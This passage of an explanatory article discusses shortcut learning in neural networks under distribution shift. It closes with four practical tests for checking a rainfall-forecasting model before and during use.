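The preference for the simpler feature did no harm until the digits stopped matching the photographs. But if the task was to recognise vehicles, the networks had not learned it at all, and their nearly perfect scores on ordinary test images hid this. Shah and colleagues also found that networks could keep relying on the simplest feature when a more complex one predicted the labels better. In that case, the bias does harm even without a shift.

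A similar problem arises when a model learns to act by imitating experts, but here the model's own actions produce the shift. Suppose it learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits most of the recordings, because braking usually lasts for several frames. But when the model drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake. Genewein and colleagues cite research by de Haan and colleagues on this kind of failure, in which the model relies on something correlated with the expert's behaviour instead of its cause.

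Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. In the LMAct benchmark, Ruoss and colleagues gave leading models of the time up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations in six interactive tasks, including chess and tic-tac-toe. Extra demonstrations often made no difference and sometimes made play worse. The models could explain the best strategy for tic-tac-toe when asked but often failed to follow it. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, but they do not attribute it specifically to shortcuts. The results may not hold for later models.

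A model can sometimes abandon a shortcut if it keeps seeing the right answers. Cowsik and colleagues showed a self-play network a series of examples in which the third byte was the sum of the first two, modulo 256. After a few examples, the network began to copy earlier bytes with high confidence. After several wrong predictions, it became much less certain. It predicted the lower four bits of the sum correctly after about four examples, and the upper four as well after about eight. Its weights never changed, so the correction came entirely from the examples in its context.

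The vehicle classifiers were frozen, so they could not update in this way. But updating helps only if the network can represent the right rule and gives it enough weight to start using it after a few examples. The networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained on fixed random programs learned little from examples, even though they too received the right answers.

### Four tests for a predictor in use

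Suppose a forecaster has a rainfall model trained on daily records from many weather stations and wants to use it at new ones. Before she relies on it, she can run four tests that may reveal different failures.

She should first hold out whole conditions instead of random cases, to reveal patterns that depend on the conditions in the training set. If she holds out random days from every station, the model will have trained on the days before and after each test day, often during the same storm. Holding out every record from some stations tests whether the pattern carries over to a new place. For a change in climate, she can hold out the wettest years or the strongest storms, as researchers did when they removed the most severe cyclones from FourCastNet's training data.

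The number of conditions matters more here than the number of days. If the model works at all ten held-out stations, it could still fail at up to 26% of similar stations, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thousands of days of data from each station would not reduce this figure.

The held-out stations also stop being a fair test if she uses them to choose the model. If a bad model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 independent bad models passes is 99.5%. She should therefore set some stations aside and test on them only after she has made her final choice.

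For a second test, she can list the features that moved together in the training record and look for cases, even a handful, where they didn't. If there are none, she can make some by shuffling one feature's values among the days, as Shah and colleagues did with the digits. If shuffling humidity leaves the forecasts unchanged, the model is ignoring humidity. The test shows which features the model relies on, but she needs real outcomes or knowledge of the physics to decide which are shortcuts. Shuffling can also create combinations that never occur in nature, and a bad forecast on one of those may not matter.

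For the third test, she runs two copies of the model on data from after a known shift. One copy receives each day's outcome and updates its weights or its context. The other is frozen. Comparing their errors over time distinguishes several failures that a single error rate would combine. Suppose each copy made about two errors per 100 days before the shift.

| Updating copy: errors in first and second 100 days | Frozen copy: errors in first and second 100 days | Likely explanation |
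|---|---|---|
| 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 | The shift did not affect the pattern |
| 12, then 3 | 12, then 12 | The old rule fails, but the model can learn the new one |
| 12, then 12 | 12, then 12 | The model cannot learn the new rule from these outcomes, or needs more of them |
| 2, then 15 | 2, then 2 | Updating itself breaks down, perhaps because the record has become longer than those in training |

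She should run this test for at least as long as she plans to use the model. She should also repeat it on data that changes more often and less often, because a model that recovers from one change a year may not recover from one every week.

Finally, she should report rare cases separately from the average. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary days and on every day with an extreme storm, and such storms occur on one day in a thousand. Its overall error rate is 1.1%, compared with 1% for a model that handles storms as well as other days. Li and Teng proved that a small average gap can hide errors of this kind.

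Separate figures for rare cases require enough of those cases. When a model makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, so after 30 storms without an error, the limit is still 10%. To lower it to 1%, she needs 300 storms without an error. At one storm per thousand days, a single station would take about 820 years to record that many, so she will have to use records from many stations or simulated storms. A storm that hits several stations on the same day counts as little more than one independent case.
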